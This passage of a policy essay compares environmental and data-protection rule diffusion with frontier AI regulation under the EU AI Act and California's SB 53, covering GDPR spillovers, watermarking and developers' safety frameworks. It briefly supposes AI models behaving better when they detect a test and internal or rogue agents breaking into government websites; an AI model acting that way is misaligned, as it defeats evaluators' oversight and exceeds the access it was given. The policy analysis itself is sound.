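A race also requires businesses that can move, and at least one industry has moved. Ito and his co-authors cite research by Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) on car battery recycling. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply, and the health of newborns near the Mexican recycling plants worsened. Mexico did not have to relax its rules to attract the work, so this was relocation rather than a race. Pollution control is also an unusually large part of this industry's costs. Holzinger and her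 co-authors cite earlier research suggesting that companies rarely leave a country because of environmental rules.

Downward competition therefore shows up more clearly in enforcement than in pollution limits, and the best evidence comes from within the United States. Companies can move between states without facing tariffs or a new currency, so the pressure to lower standards is probably greater there than between countries. But states are also subject to federal minimum standards, and countries have no equivalent. Inspections and fines are also much harder to compare across countries than laws are, so an international race in enforcement could easily have gone unnoticed.

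### Released models and what happens inside the laboratory

The duties in frontier AI laws divide in a similar way. Some concern the model that customers use, and others concern what the developer does before release or out of public view.

| Duty on the developer | Closest environmental match | What a foreign regulator could check without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Make the released model refuse to help with weapons | Product standard | Whether the model refuses |
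| Evaluate the model for dangerous abilities before release | Process standard, but with results that others can check | Whether the released model has those abilities |
| Keep hazardous material out of the training data | Process standard that changes the product | What the model seems to know, but not what it learned from |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Process standard | Very little |
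| Assess the risks of models used only inside the company | Process standard | Almost nothing |

If AI regulation follows the pattern of car exhaust standards, requirements on released models should spread most easily between countries. A country with enough customers can test a model and restrict its sale, so every developer that sells there has to meet the same standard. Domestic developers then have less reason to complain that foreign rivals have an advantage.

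The comparison with cars has limits even here, because a government can't stop a model at the border once its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Tests can also mislead. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to run cleanly during official tests but not on the road, and an AI model might likewise behave better when it can detect a test.

Foreign markets have much less influence over AI companies' security and their internal use of AI. Even if Australia had banned the sale of every OpenAI product that failed a safety test, the company's internal agent might still have broken into the Medicare website.

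The EU has partly got around this by attaching rules about process to the product. A developer that offers a model with systemic risk in Europe must protect the model's weights, even if it keeps them in California. In law, the EU can then penalise a company in its market for weak security at an American data centre, whereas Germany usually could not penalise a Japanese factory for its pollution. Weak security is hard to detect, however, because the AI Office has to rely largely on the developer's own documents or on outside auditors.

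ISO 14001 is a useful comparison for California's SB 53, which also has companies write the plans they must follow. If developers respond as certified manufacturers did, they will improve what outsiders can see, such as published test results, before they improve security or supervision of internal models. A regulator that wants equal effort on both would need inspectors or auditors who can look inside the company.

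The success of process standards on river pollution offers only limited hope for AI regulation. Factories that poison a river mostly harm people nearby, so *H*, the harm that a rule prevents at home in the earlier two-country example, is a large part of the total harm. *H* may be only a small part of the total harm from a stolen AI model.

Carbon dioxide is a closer match to AI, because its harm also spreads across the world. In 1980 none of the 24 countries had a policy on carbon dioxide from heavy industry, and by 2000 about 71 per cent did. Governments will evidently adopt rules that mostly benefit foreigners. But that figure counts even very weak policies, and one would expect weak rules when each country bears the cost of its own rules and shares the benefit with the others.

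If countries start competing over frontier AI safety, the American evidence suggests looking at enforcement before repeals. A government could keep its law on security and internal models but hire few inspectors, accept safety reports with little detail, or never ask a developer for more information. A legislature could also forbid its regulator to require more than a larger country does, much as many American states have done with pollution limits.

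## Data protection as a test of whether a large market's rules reach abroad

Politicians who want the EU AI Act to shape rules abroad often point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2019, Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen both called for a GDPR for AI, as Siegmann and Anderljung recall. The GDPR governs how organisations collect, use and share information about identifiable people. Since 25 May 2018 it has given people rights, including the right to see the data a company holds about them and have it erased. It also raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum had ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the member state.

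Data protection is a harder test of the Brussels effect than car emissions rules, because a website can show different pages to visitors from different countries, while a carmaker has to redesign an engine to meet a strict limit. Data protection is also closer to AI, because the companies involved sell software and some of them, such as Google, now build frontier models.

### Most of the laws are older than the GDPR

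Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian law professor, has counted the countries that followed. His *172 countries with data privacy laws* gives the latest total. *2020 ends a decade of 62 new data privacy laws*, which he wrote with Cottier, gives the decade totals. The other totals come from his *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills* (2015) and *Global Data Privacy Laws 2017*.

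| Date | Countries with a data protection law |
|---|---|
| End of 1979 | 10 |
| End of 1989 | 20 |
| End of 1999 | 40 |
| End of 2009 | 80 |
| January 2015 | 109 |
| January 2017 | 120 |
| End of 2019 | 142 |
| March 2025 | 172 |

About 70 per cent of the countries in the latest count already had a data protection law in January 2017, more than a year before the GDPR applied. An average of 6.2 countries a year adopted their first law in the 2010s, and 5.4 a year have done so since 2020. The GDPR therefore did not obviously speed up adoption, though fewer countries were left to adopt a law. *Sheherezade and the 101 Data Privacy Laws*, which counted 99 countries with laws in mid-2013, already forecast that almost every economically significant country would have one within a decade.

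Europe may still have influenced the older laws, because the GDPR replaced a 1995 EU directive that had its own limits on sending data abroad. But a government that already had a law in 2015 can't have copied it from the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016.

The GDPR's influence should be easier to see in the laws that countries have rewritten since. Privacy Laws & Business, a specialist publisher, observed in 2019 that countries updating their laws had strengthened them in ways that reflected parts of the GDPR. Greenleaf concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that these revisions now matter more than countries' first data privacy laws.

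### The reward for an equivalent law

The EU gives other governments a reason to copy its law that has nothing to do with how companies design their products. Schwartz and Peifer (2017), in *Transatlantic Data Privacy Law*, describe the strict limits that the EU sets on sending personal data to countries that protect it too little. A country can escape most of these limits by obtaining an adequacy decision:

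1. The European Commission examines the country's law and practice, including whether its regulator is independent and whether people can go to court.
2. If the Commission judges the protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, it consults European regulators and the member states, then adopts the decision.
3. Companies can then send personal data from the EU to that country almost as freely as from France to Germany. Elsewhere, they usually need special contracts and legal checks.
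4. The Commission reviews the decision at least every four years and can withdraw it. The EU's highest court can also annul it, as it did with arrangements for the United States in 2015 and 2020.

Suppose 2,000 companies in a country handle data for European clients, and each spends €20,000 a year on the contracts and checks. An adequacy decision would save them €40 million a year. If the regulator costs €10 million a year and the new law costs other companies €20 million, the country gains €10 million a year, not counting any benefit to its citizens' privacy. The 2,000 companies also have a reason to lobby for the law.

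Offering an adequacy decision is a form of coercion, like an IMF loan with conditions. It pressures governments directly, whereas Bradford's mechanism starts with companies.

Albania shows how hard it can be to tell why a country copied the GDPR. It passed a data protection law in March 2008, ten years before the GDPR applied. In December 2024 its parliament replaced that law with one that states its alignment with the GDPR, according to CEPA, and the new law took effect in February 2025. Albania therefore counts both as a country that had a law before the GDPR and as one that copied it. But Albania is a candidate for EU membership, and candidates have to adopt EU law, so it would have had a strong reason to rewrite its law even if it gained nothing from free data flows.

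Other countries passed privacy laws without getting an EU adequacy decision. Bloomberg Law's *A Look at New Trends*, written around 2017, lists fourteen jurisdictions in Asia and the Pacific with comprehensive privacy laws, and only New Zealand had an adequacy decision. Some of the other thirteen may have hoped for one later, but many evidently had additional reasons to legislate.

No frontier AI safety law in the EU, California or New York offers a comparable reward. If Canada copied Article 55 of the AI Act word for word, a Canadian developer would still owe the AI Office the same tests and reports as a developer from a country with no AI law. Almada lists several other ways in which the EU could promote the Act, such as training foreign regulators and supporting local institutions. These could help other countries copy the Act, but they don't give those countries' companies easier access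 to the European market in return.

### Tracking on websites outside the EU

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tested whether websites changed their behaviour where the GDPR did not apply. They followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. When a page loads, it often contacts outside companies that supply advertising, visitor statistics or videos, and those companies can then collect data about the visitor.

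The researchers counted how many outside domains each site contacted and how many of those set a cookie, a small file that lets a company recognise the same device later. They estimated how much each number jumped or dropped when the GDPR took effect, after allowing for the trends before and after.

| Where the website is based | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
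|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row is evidence of a de facto Brussels effect, since the law required nothing of those sites. But the drop in outside domains was less than a third as large as for European sites with European visitors, and it had reversed by mid-November 2018, when these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR.

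Their use of cookies also returned to its earlier level, then fell again in late 2018, as it did in the other three groups. Apple and Firefox had just changed their browsers to block tracking cookies, and Peukert and colleagues suggest that websites or their suppliers may have been responding to these changes.

The GDPR could have influenced any website in the world, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. But they checked one rival explanation, the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, which broke in March 2018. Websites cut their contacts with Facebook much more sharply after the GDPR took effect than after the scandal.

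Some owners in the bottom row may also have feared that the law covered them. The GDPR applies to foreign sites that target or monitor people in the EU, and in 2018 it was unclear where regulators would draw that line. The data on visitors' countries was also incomplete, so a site in this group might have had some European visitors. An owner who removed a tracker to avoid a possible fine had a different motive from one who wanted to avoid the expense of running two versions of the site.

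Google received slightly less traffic from these websites, but its rivals lost more, so its market share grew by about 0.3 percentage points from roughly 30 per cent. A strict rule can therefore strengthen a dominant company, and websites that follow the rule abroad may spread this side effect.

### What American users were promised

A website can remove a tracker without giving its visitors any new rights. To examine those rights, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 popular websites about once a week from November 2017 to October 2019 for *Cost-Based California Effects*. Of these websites, 357 were popular in the United States and run by companies outside the EU.

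Many companies rewrote their privacy policies when the GDPR took effect. Between early April and early July 2018, the average European policy grew by 59.6 per cent and the average American one by 16.7 per cent, though the text added to American policies did not always help Americans.

Frankenreiter therefore picked 150 of the American policies at random and scored them against nine GDPR requirements, such as telling users they can have their data erased. Each policy got one score for how it treated Americans and another for how it treated Europeans.

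| American websites in October 2018 | American users | EU users |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that met more than half of the nine requirements | 10 of 150 | 52 of 150 |
| Average number of requirements met | 1.2 | 3.0 |

In 58 of the 150 policies, Europeans got better terms than Americans. Amazon, for example, rewrote the policies on its European sites and left the American one unchanged. Pinterest had a single policy but reserved some rights for Europeans. In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could have their data erased, then in January 2019 limited this to "certain jurisdictions". Google and Facebook adopted new policies worldwide, and people often cite them as proof of the Brussels effect, but Frankenreiter, writing in ProMarket, calls them "outliers, not the norm".

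Frankenreiter also tested whether some companies gave everyone the same terms because keeping two versions was costly. If so, uniform terms should be most common among companies with many European users, because they have fewer customers elsewhere to lose money on. Uniform terms should also be more common among small companies, because a large one can spread the cost of a second version over more users.

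Neither pattern appeared among the 70 websites that had strengthened their policies. The share of European users made no clear difference. Larger sites were more likely to give everyone the same terms, as were dating and adult sites, whose customers have reason to care about privacy. Frankenreiter suspects that companies extended the rights to everyone to win customers' trust or, in the case of the largest, to persuade American politicians that a new law was unnecessary.

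How long the protection lasts depends partly on why a company follows EU rules everywhere. A company that does it for its reputation can stop when customers lose interest, but one that would lose money by keeping a separate version for the EU has a reason to continue.

### Why another study found so much more uniformity

In *Filling the Void* (2024), Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Kevin Davis, law professors at New York University, compared the privacy policies on companies' American and European websites. They found that 75 per cent of the companies used the same policy for both, and they think the cost of following different standards in different parts of a company helps explain this. NYU Law's *Catching Spills* puts the sample at 177 companies and reports that they were more likely to promise Americans a protection if it was cheap to provide.

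The two studies differ less than they seem to. In Frankenreiter's sample, 92 of the 150 policies (61 per cent) did not favour Europeans, but at least 82 of those 92 met no more than half of the requirements for anyone. A company can treat Americans and Europeans equally while giving both little protection. The same wording on both sites also doesn't guarantee the same rights, as Pinterest shows.

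The samples differ as well. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied companies with websites for both markets. Frankenreiter started from the sites Americans visit most, some of which may have had little business in Europe.

The strongest predictor in Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's study was whether a company had a physical presence in the EU. They suggest that lawyers in the European office persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously, an influence that theories based on compliance costs had largely overlooked. But the GDPR can cover a European office's dealings with customers outside the EU, so some companies may have been obeying the law, or being cautious, rather than going beyond what it required.

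Peukert and colleagues measured trackers, which are part of a website's code. A company that removes a tracker for Europeans may find it simplest to remove it for everyone. A right to erasure is easier to restrict to Europeans, because staff can check where someone lives before they act on a request. Frankenreiter accepts that this difference may explain why Peukert and colleagues found an effect abroad that did not appear in privacy policies. But websites can also vary what their code does by location. Frankenreiter cites research by Dabrowski and co-authors, who found that many sites treated visitors in the EU differently when setting cookies.

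Facebook's case shows the risk of relying on a company's promises alone. In April 2018 it said it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on. But according to a US government complaint that Frankenreiter cites, Facebook turned the feature on automatically for many Americans, while Europeans had to opt in. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a case that included this allegation.

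### Did governments copy the GDPR or something else?

Governments have clearly borrowed from the GDPR. Crum cites research that traces the GDPR's influence on California's 2018 consumer privacy law and Brazil's data protection law. Twelve countries passed their first data protection laws between early 2021 and March 2022, and Greenleaf finds in *Now 157 Countries* that the GDPR substantially influenced most of these laws.

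Some of the resemblance may come from Convention 108, a data protection treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981 and that countries outside Europe can join. Members have to write its principles into their own law, which partly explains why their laws are similar. In 2017 Greenleaf called it the only viable global treaty on data privacy. The Council modernised the convention in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, and *Global Data Privacy Laws 2019* (Greenleaf, 2019) describes many countries updating their laws following both.

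This is Galton's problem again, because two similar laws may both derive from the convention. Researchers can look for provisions that appear in only the GDPR or only the convention. A law that lets people move their data to a competing service, for example, more likely follows the GDPR, since the convention has no such right. But the two sources of influence reinforce each other. Under the GDPR's preamble, the Commission should take account of whether a country has joined the convention, so a government can join it partly in the hope of an adequacy decision.

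Demand for privacy at home is another explanation. According to CEPA, many countries adopted European-style rules because they shared Europe's concerns, as well as to keep data flowing. MLex's *Eager to share in global digital economy* mentions a Jamaican court that looked outside Europe, citing an Indian Supreme Court ruling that privacy is a fundamental right. Schwartz's *Global Data Privacy* (2019) questions the common view of the EU as "the world's privacy cop", imposing its law on others through market power alone.

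A scheme without the EU's reward did much worse. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, whose members include the United States and Japan, lets companies obtain a certificate for how they handle data across borders. Greenleaf reports that only 24 American and 3 Japanese companies had one by early 2019. The certificate did not give them free access to data from the EU, which may be one reason so few sought it.

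The United States is the most important exception to the GDPR's spread. By July 2026, 24 American states had comprehensive privacy laws, according to *International & U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know*, but there was no federal one. Vogel and Bradford expect companies that already follow a strict foreign rule to lobby for it at home. Several of the largest American companies had adopted GDPR-style policies by 2018, but Congress did not pass a law. Davis points out that voluntary compliance could even weaken the case for legislation, because it leaves reformers with less to complain about.

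### A law is only the start

Greenleaf's totals include countries whose regulators do little, so they don't measure how many people have better privacy. The totals also depend on what counts as a law. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, count 28 fewer countries than Greenleaf did at about the same time.

Some governments take years to put a law into practice. India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. About a decade after the EU adopted the GDPR, *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed India's rules for bringing that act into force among the previous year's changes. Over the same period, Ecuador and Indonesia had set up new agencies to enforce their laws. Putting a law into practice slowly is different from adopting it only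 on paper, but citizens can hardly tell the two apart until their country has a working regulator.

Enforcement is uneven even in the EU. *Unlocking growth*, by Decarolis and Firullo, finds that national regulators interpret the GDPR differently and supervise companies with different intensity. In October 2018, just over four months after the law took effect, 73 of the 96 European websites whose policies Frankenreiter scored met most of the nine requirements, and almost a quarter did not. Regulators have since imposed some very large penalties, including a €1.2 billion fine on Meta. A foreign government can easily copy the maximum fine, but it will struggle to collect anything similar from a company that could leave its market at little cost.

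### Europe loosens, others build their own gates

The EU is now reconsidering the model that other countries copied. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR alongside its amendment to the AI Act. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to regulators, and would have to report only breaches that pose a high risk to people.

If the EU adopts such changes, some countries will have stricter laws than the one they copied, and their response will help show why they copied it. A government that mainly wanted data to flow could relax its law and still keep it equivalent to the EU's, while one that was responding to its citizens' concerns would have less reason to relax it.

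The EU is also no longer the only large market with strict conditions on data transfers. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* describes new American limits on sending bulk sensitive data to "countries of concern" and a Chinese system with three legal routes for sending data abroad. Saudi Arabia published its own standard contracts for transfers in 2024. Matching the EU's law may no longer be enough for a country that wants to exchange data freely with all of these markets.

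The EU could in principle create a version of adequacy for frontier AI. The AI Office might accept a foreign regulator's review of a model in place of its own if the foreign law was equivalent and the regulator enforced it. That would save developers from a second review and give their governments a reason to copy the European rules.

But almost every country has companies that handle Europeans' data, while very few have a frontier developer. The reward would therefore mean a lot to the United States or China but almost nothing to Kenya or Peru. To interest governments like Kenya's and Peru's, the EU would have to offer something useful to countries without a frontier developer, such as its safety test results or early warning of serious incidents.

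## What AI developers do when one market is stricter than the rest

After the GDPR took effect, some websites outside the EU dropped trackers for everyone, while many American companies gave new privacy rights only to Europeans. AI developers now face a similar choice under the AI Act. Those that want to comply have four options, and each would be evidence for a different view of how rules spread.

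| Response | What it would suggest if it were common |
|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | A large market can spread its rules abroad, as Bradford argues |
| Differentiate | Strict rules mostly protect people in the strict market |
| Withhold the product | The market is worth less to developers than its government assumes, which weakens its bargaining power |
| Relocate | Strict rules drive business away, as people who fear a race to the bottom expect |

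### One watermarking rule, two responses

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI in the EU to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. This is a transparency rule rather than a frontier safety rule, but it is a useful comparison because two leading developers responded to it differently.

A language model writes roughly one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. Normally it picks among them with a random number. Anthropic's watermark computes that number from a secret key and the previous few words. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices in a long passage fit it.

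Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region" and will keep looking at other approaches. OpenAI marks eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the EU, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Business customers who build on OpenAI's models can choose to use the watermark wherever they are.

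In the decision model described earlier, a developer sells one version everywhere if that costs less than maintaining two. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* suggests that Anthropic may have been saving computing power, since running a separate version of a model for each region can take a lot. OpenAI evidently could afford a regional version.

Marking everything also has drawbacks, mainly that it annoys customers. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that the mark might appear on text Claude had only proofread. The Act exempts proofreading, as Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*. Anthropic later said lightly edited text would often contain too few of Claude's own words for anyone to detect the mark. If customers outside Europe keep complaining and Anthropic finds a cheap way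 to mark text by region, it could stop marking their text, much as Airbnb withdrew its worldwide right to erasure.

OpenAI's choice could still spread the rule a little. A Brazilian company that builds a product on OpenAI's model and sells it in Europe must mark the product's output, so it has a reason to turn the watermark on. Slaughter and May describe business customers making such demands of model developers.

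### Does the model change, or only the paperwork?

Schwab and colleagues summarise the same disagreement about separate versions in the debate on frontier safety. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argued in April 2026 that companies can easily comply with the AI Act in Europe alone. He thinks companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data under the GDPR, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. But an AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures. Training the model is the expensive part, and the developer has to do that only once.

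In October 2025, M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety, had reached the opposite conclusion about the EU's Code of Practice. She argues that developers that sign the Code will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself rather than to the products built on it, and customising a model for each market is expensive.

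They disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changing the models themselves. He adds that EU requirements would have to be specific early enough to influence the models' design. His contrast with the GDPR also makes that law look harder to confine to Europe than Frankenreiter found.

Iradukunda's argument depends on where developers put their safeguards. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, that training is part of the model in every market, but a separate filter is much easier to switch off outside Europe.

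The duties therefore have to be judged one at a time.

| Duty | What a developer could confine to the EU | What other countries would probably get anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The report it sends to the AI Office | Any improvement to a shared model that results from the assessment |
| Evaluation before release | The deadline, if it launches elsewhere first | The benefit of the tests, once it has run them |
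| Safeguards | Filters and checks on users | Refusals trained into a shared model |
| Security of the weights | Very little, if every market uses the same weights | Protection against theft |
| Incident reports | The report itself | Repairs to a shared model |
| Public summaries | Nothing | The published text |

Weight security most clearly supports Iradukunda's argument, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, so protecting them in one country isn't enough. Christoph's argument is most clearly supported by incident reporting, since telling the AI Office about a rogue agent doesn't inform the Australian government, even if the agent broke into an Australian website.

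Evaluation is harder to classify, because the results of a test apply wherever people use the same model, but the EU can require the test only before the model goes on sale in Europe. A developer could launch in the United States in March, finish its evaluations in May and launch in Europe in June. Americans would then have used the model for about two months before its evaluations were finished. A delayed European launch may therefore mean that the EU's rule is working in Europe but not spreading to other countries.

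Developers can also easily confine the effects of the EU's strongest powers to Europe. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. But such an order covers only the European market, so the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere. The order would have an effect abroad only if customers or regulators there took it as a warning.

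Christoph's earlier article is more optimistic about paperwork. In *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026), he imagines a compliance team choosing between a set of documents written only for Europe and one that other regulators can use too. He wants the AI Office to standardise what an evaluation summary contains:

- the version of the model tested;
- how much access the evaluators had;
- how they tried to draw out dangerous abilities;
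- the statistical tests they used;
- the hazards they covered.

A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the results without repeating the tests. If the AI Office instead accepts reports in any form, Christoph expects each country to design its own template, and a developer might have to prepare five sets of documents. He acknowledges that countries with their own AI industries may prefer their own system even if it costs more.

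This could spread European paperwork without any change to the model. It would do more for governments that want to regulate than for people in countries whose governments do not, because someone still has to request the documents and act on them.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Most leading Western developers accepted the whole Code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the Code's copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were not on the list.

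Meta must still comply with the law despite refusing to sign the Code, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out. Companies that sign the whole Code could still be fined, because signing is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the Code's text as quoted by Slaughter and May.

Developers had other reasons to sign. According to Slaughter and May, they felt pressure from the AI Office and from competitors signing. The Commission also promises signatories "increased trust". This resembles emulation between governments.

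xAI's choice is the most informative for safety. It accepted the chapter on severe risks while rejecting the rest, which suggests that it found the safety duties cheaper or more reasonable than the copyright ones. Another possible reason is that xAI already did much of what the chapter requires.

### Did safety frameworks change?

Signing the Code affects safety only if it changes what developers do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would push developers towards safer practices. But many of the practices in the Code were older than the Code itself. Stelling, Yang and colleagues' *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) compared the Code's third draft with what more than a dozen companies had already published. For most of the safety measures, it found relevant passages in the documents of at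 least five companies.

That shows the drafters borrowed heavily from industry, but not that the companies already complied, since a passage can be relevant and still commit a company to less than the Code requires. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the month of the Seoul promises. If all three now have a framework that meets European and Californian law, that is partly because lawmakers copied from the companies.

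Changes to the frameworks since 2025 are better evidence, though they don't all point the same way.

| Date | Change | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion in its framework and says it may loosen safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | The Code is still a draft |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation to its framework and extends safety reviews to some large internal uses | The Code is two months old |
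| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for California | SB 53 is about to take effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause training if its safeguards fall behind | The EU's duties and SB 53 both apply |

Google DeepMind's change looks most like an effect of the Code, which requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation. The timing fits, and the company's framework isn't limited to Europe. But Google DeepMind had been researching manipulation for years and presented the change as a result of that work. It had also seen drafts of the Code, so even a change made before the final text might have been a response to the Code.

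Anthropic's compliance framework is easier to attribute to regulation, because the company wrote it for SB 53. The law clearly affected Anthropic's paperwork, but much of the framework's content came from policies the company already had, so it is weaker evidence that Anthropic changed how it tests or protects its models.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 shows how little the new laws limit some changes to a developer's safety framework. The company's leaders argued that pausing alone made little sense if competitors carried on, which is the reasoning in the race models described earlier. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for breaking the promises in its framework, but the developer can lawfully weaken those promises as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

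The EU may be stricter on this point. Clauses like the one OpenAI added in April 2025 are called marginal-risk clauses, because they let a developer argue that its model adds little danger if a rival's unsafe model is already available. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office told the Code's signatories in July 2026 that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. This could prevent a race in which each developer cites the others' carelessness to justify weaker safeguards. A developer that applied the limit only in Europe would need to keep stronger safeguards there than elsewhere, so the effect abroad again depends on whether it adds those safeguards with filters or by changing the model.

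The requirements most likely to have changed what companies do are the ones they didn't already follow voluntarily, such as sending California regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries aren't public. Researchers can see how published frameworks have changed, but most of the evidence on whether anything else has changed goes to regulators.

### What 2,973 companies disclose

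In *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari reports on data the Thomson Reuters Foundation collected from 2,973 companies of all kinds around the world. Thirteen per cent had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53 per cent cited the EU AI Act, and 47 per cent of the companies that cited it were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is visible but "not yet broad-based".

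The percentages sound larger than the numbers behind them.

| Group | Approximate number of companies | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| All companies studied | 2,973 | 100% |
| Have an AI governance framework | 386 | 13% |
| Framework cites the EU AI Act | 205 | 7% |
| Cite the Act and are based outside the EU | 96 | 3% |

About 34 companies in the last group, or 35 per cent, are American, and nearly 40 per cent are technology companies.

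The 47 per cent figure should also be compared with the share of all companies in the sample that were based outside the EU. If that share were 80 per cent of the 2,973 companies, about 4 per cent of foreign companies would cite the Act, compared with 18 per cent of European ones. That would still be some influence abroad, but "nearly half" would mainly reflect how many foreign companies the foundation had studied.

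Hajdari writes that the foreign companies have no legal duty to follow the Act but, as she also explains, it covers companies anywhere if people in the EU use their AI systems. An American company that cites the Act because it sells hiring software in Germany is preparing to obey a law that applies to it. To find a de facto Brussels effect, researchers would need to know whether the company gives job applicants in Ohio the same protection as those in Germany.

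A company can also cite a law without complying with it. Only 12.4 per cent of all the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it in practice. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article on the same data, warns that "influence is not the same as impact", though it supports the idea that the Act is spreading.

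The study has little bearing on frontier safety in any case, because hardly any of the 2,973 companies can have trained a frontier model. Frontier developers are few enough for researchers to examine individually. Hajdari says Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI aligned with parts of the Code to keep their access to the European market.

### Products that reached Europeans late

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for several AI products. The best-known delays had causes other than AI regulation, though critics often blame it.

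Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU in June 2024, after Ireland's data protection regulator objected to its plans to train AI on Europeans' posts. A limited version arrived in March 2025. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features on European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms work with rivals' products. Neither delay resulted from the AI Act's duties for frontier models, which did not apply until August 2025.

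Meta went further with Llama 4, which it released for download in April 2025. The licence doesn't allow people or companies based in the EU to use the models, though they may use products that others build with them. Meta had earlier complained that European regulation was unpredictable, but its main dispute at the time was over personal data. Even so, developers that publish weights have a particular reason to worry about the AI Act, because they can't add a European filter to copies that people have already downloaded.

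In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on websites, but Europeans had to wait a few weeks longer. OpenAI did not cite a law as the reason. The delay also covered Switzerland, which is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Comparisons like this can help separate the possible causes of a delay. A delay caused by the frontier duties should affect models above the computing threshold and end once the developer has finished its evaluations and report. A privacy problem should mostly affect products that use personal data. The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, so it can explain a delay at Apple or Meta but not at Anthropic.

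In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Fable and Mythos models because of American export controls rather than European law.

Slaughter and May expect the AI Act to delay some features or keep them out of Europe. One reason is that the Act can apply to a company outside the EU if people in the EU use what its AI produces. If an Indian company's AI makes a picture that is then shared on European social media, the company might in theory fall under the Act, though the Commission says incidental and unforeseeable use should not be enough. A small company without European customers might respond by trying to block European users.

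A frontier developer has much more to lose by leaving the EU market. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) reports that American chatbots receive more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic. That gives the EU some bargaining power, since a developer that withdrew would leave its European users to its rivals.

Nagrath, who writes for an American think tank that opposes much of the EU's technology regulation, thinks the possible fines are out of proportion. She cites the Act's top fine of 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, but that is for prohibited uses. The maximum for breaking the duties on general-purpose models is 3 per cent. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so its maximum fine would be about $8.5 billion, almost two thirds of the roughly $13 billion a year it expected from AI worldwide. A diversified company might therefore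 withhold a risky product sooner than a company that sells only AI, if it thought a large fine was likely.

### Would developers or their training move?

The EU's duties depend on where a developer sells a model, so moving would do little to help it escape them. SB 53 likewise defines a frontier developer by the computing power it uses for training, without mentioning where its headquarters are. A company that moved from San Francisco to Austin but kept its Californian customers could not assume that SB 53 no longer applied to it.

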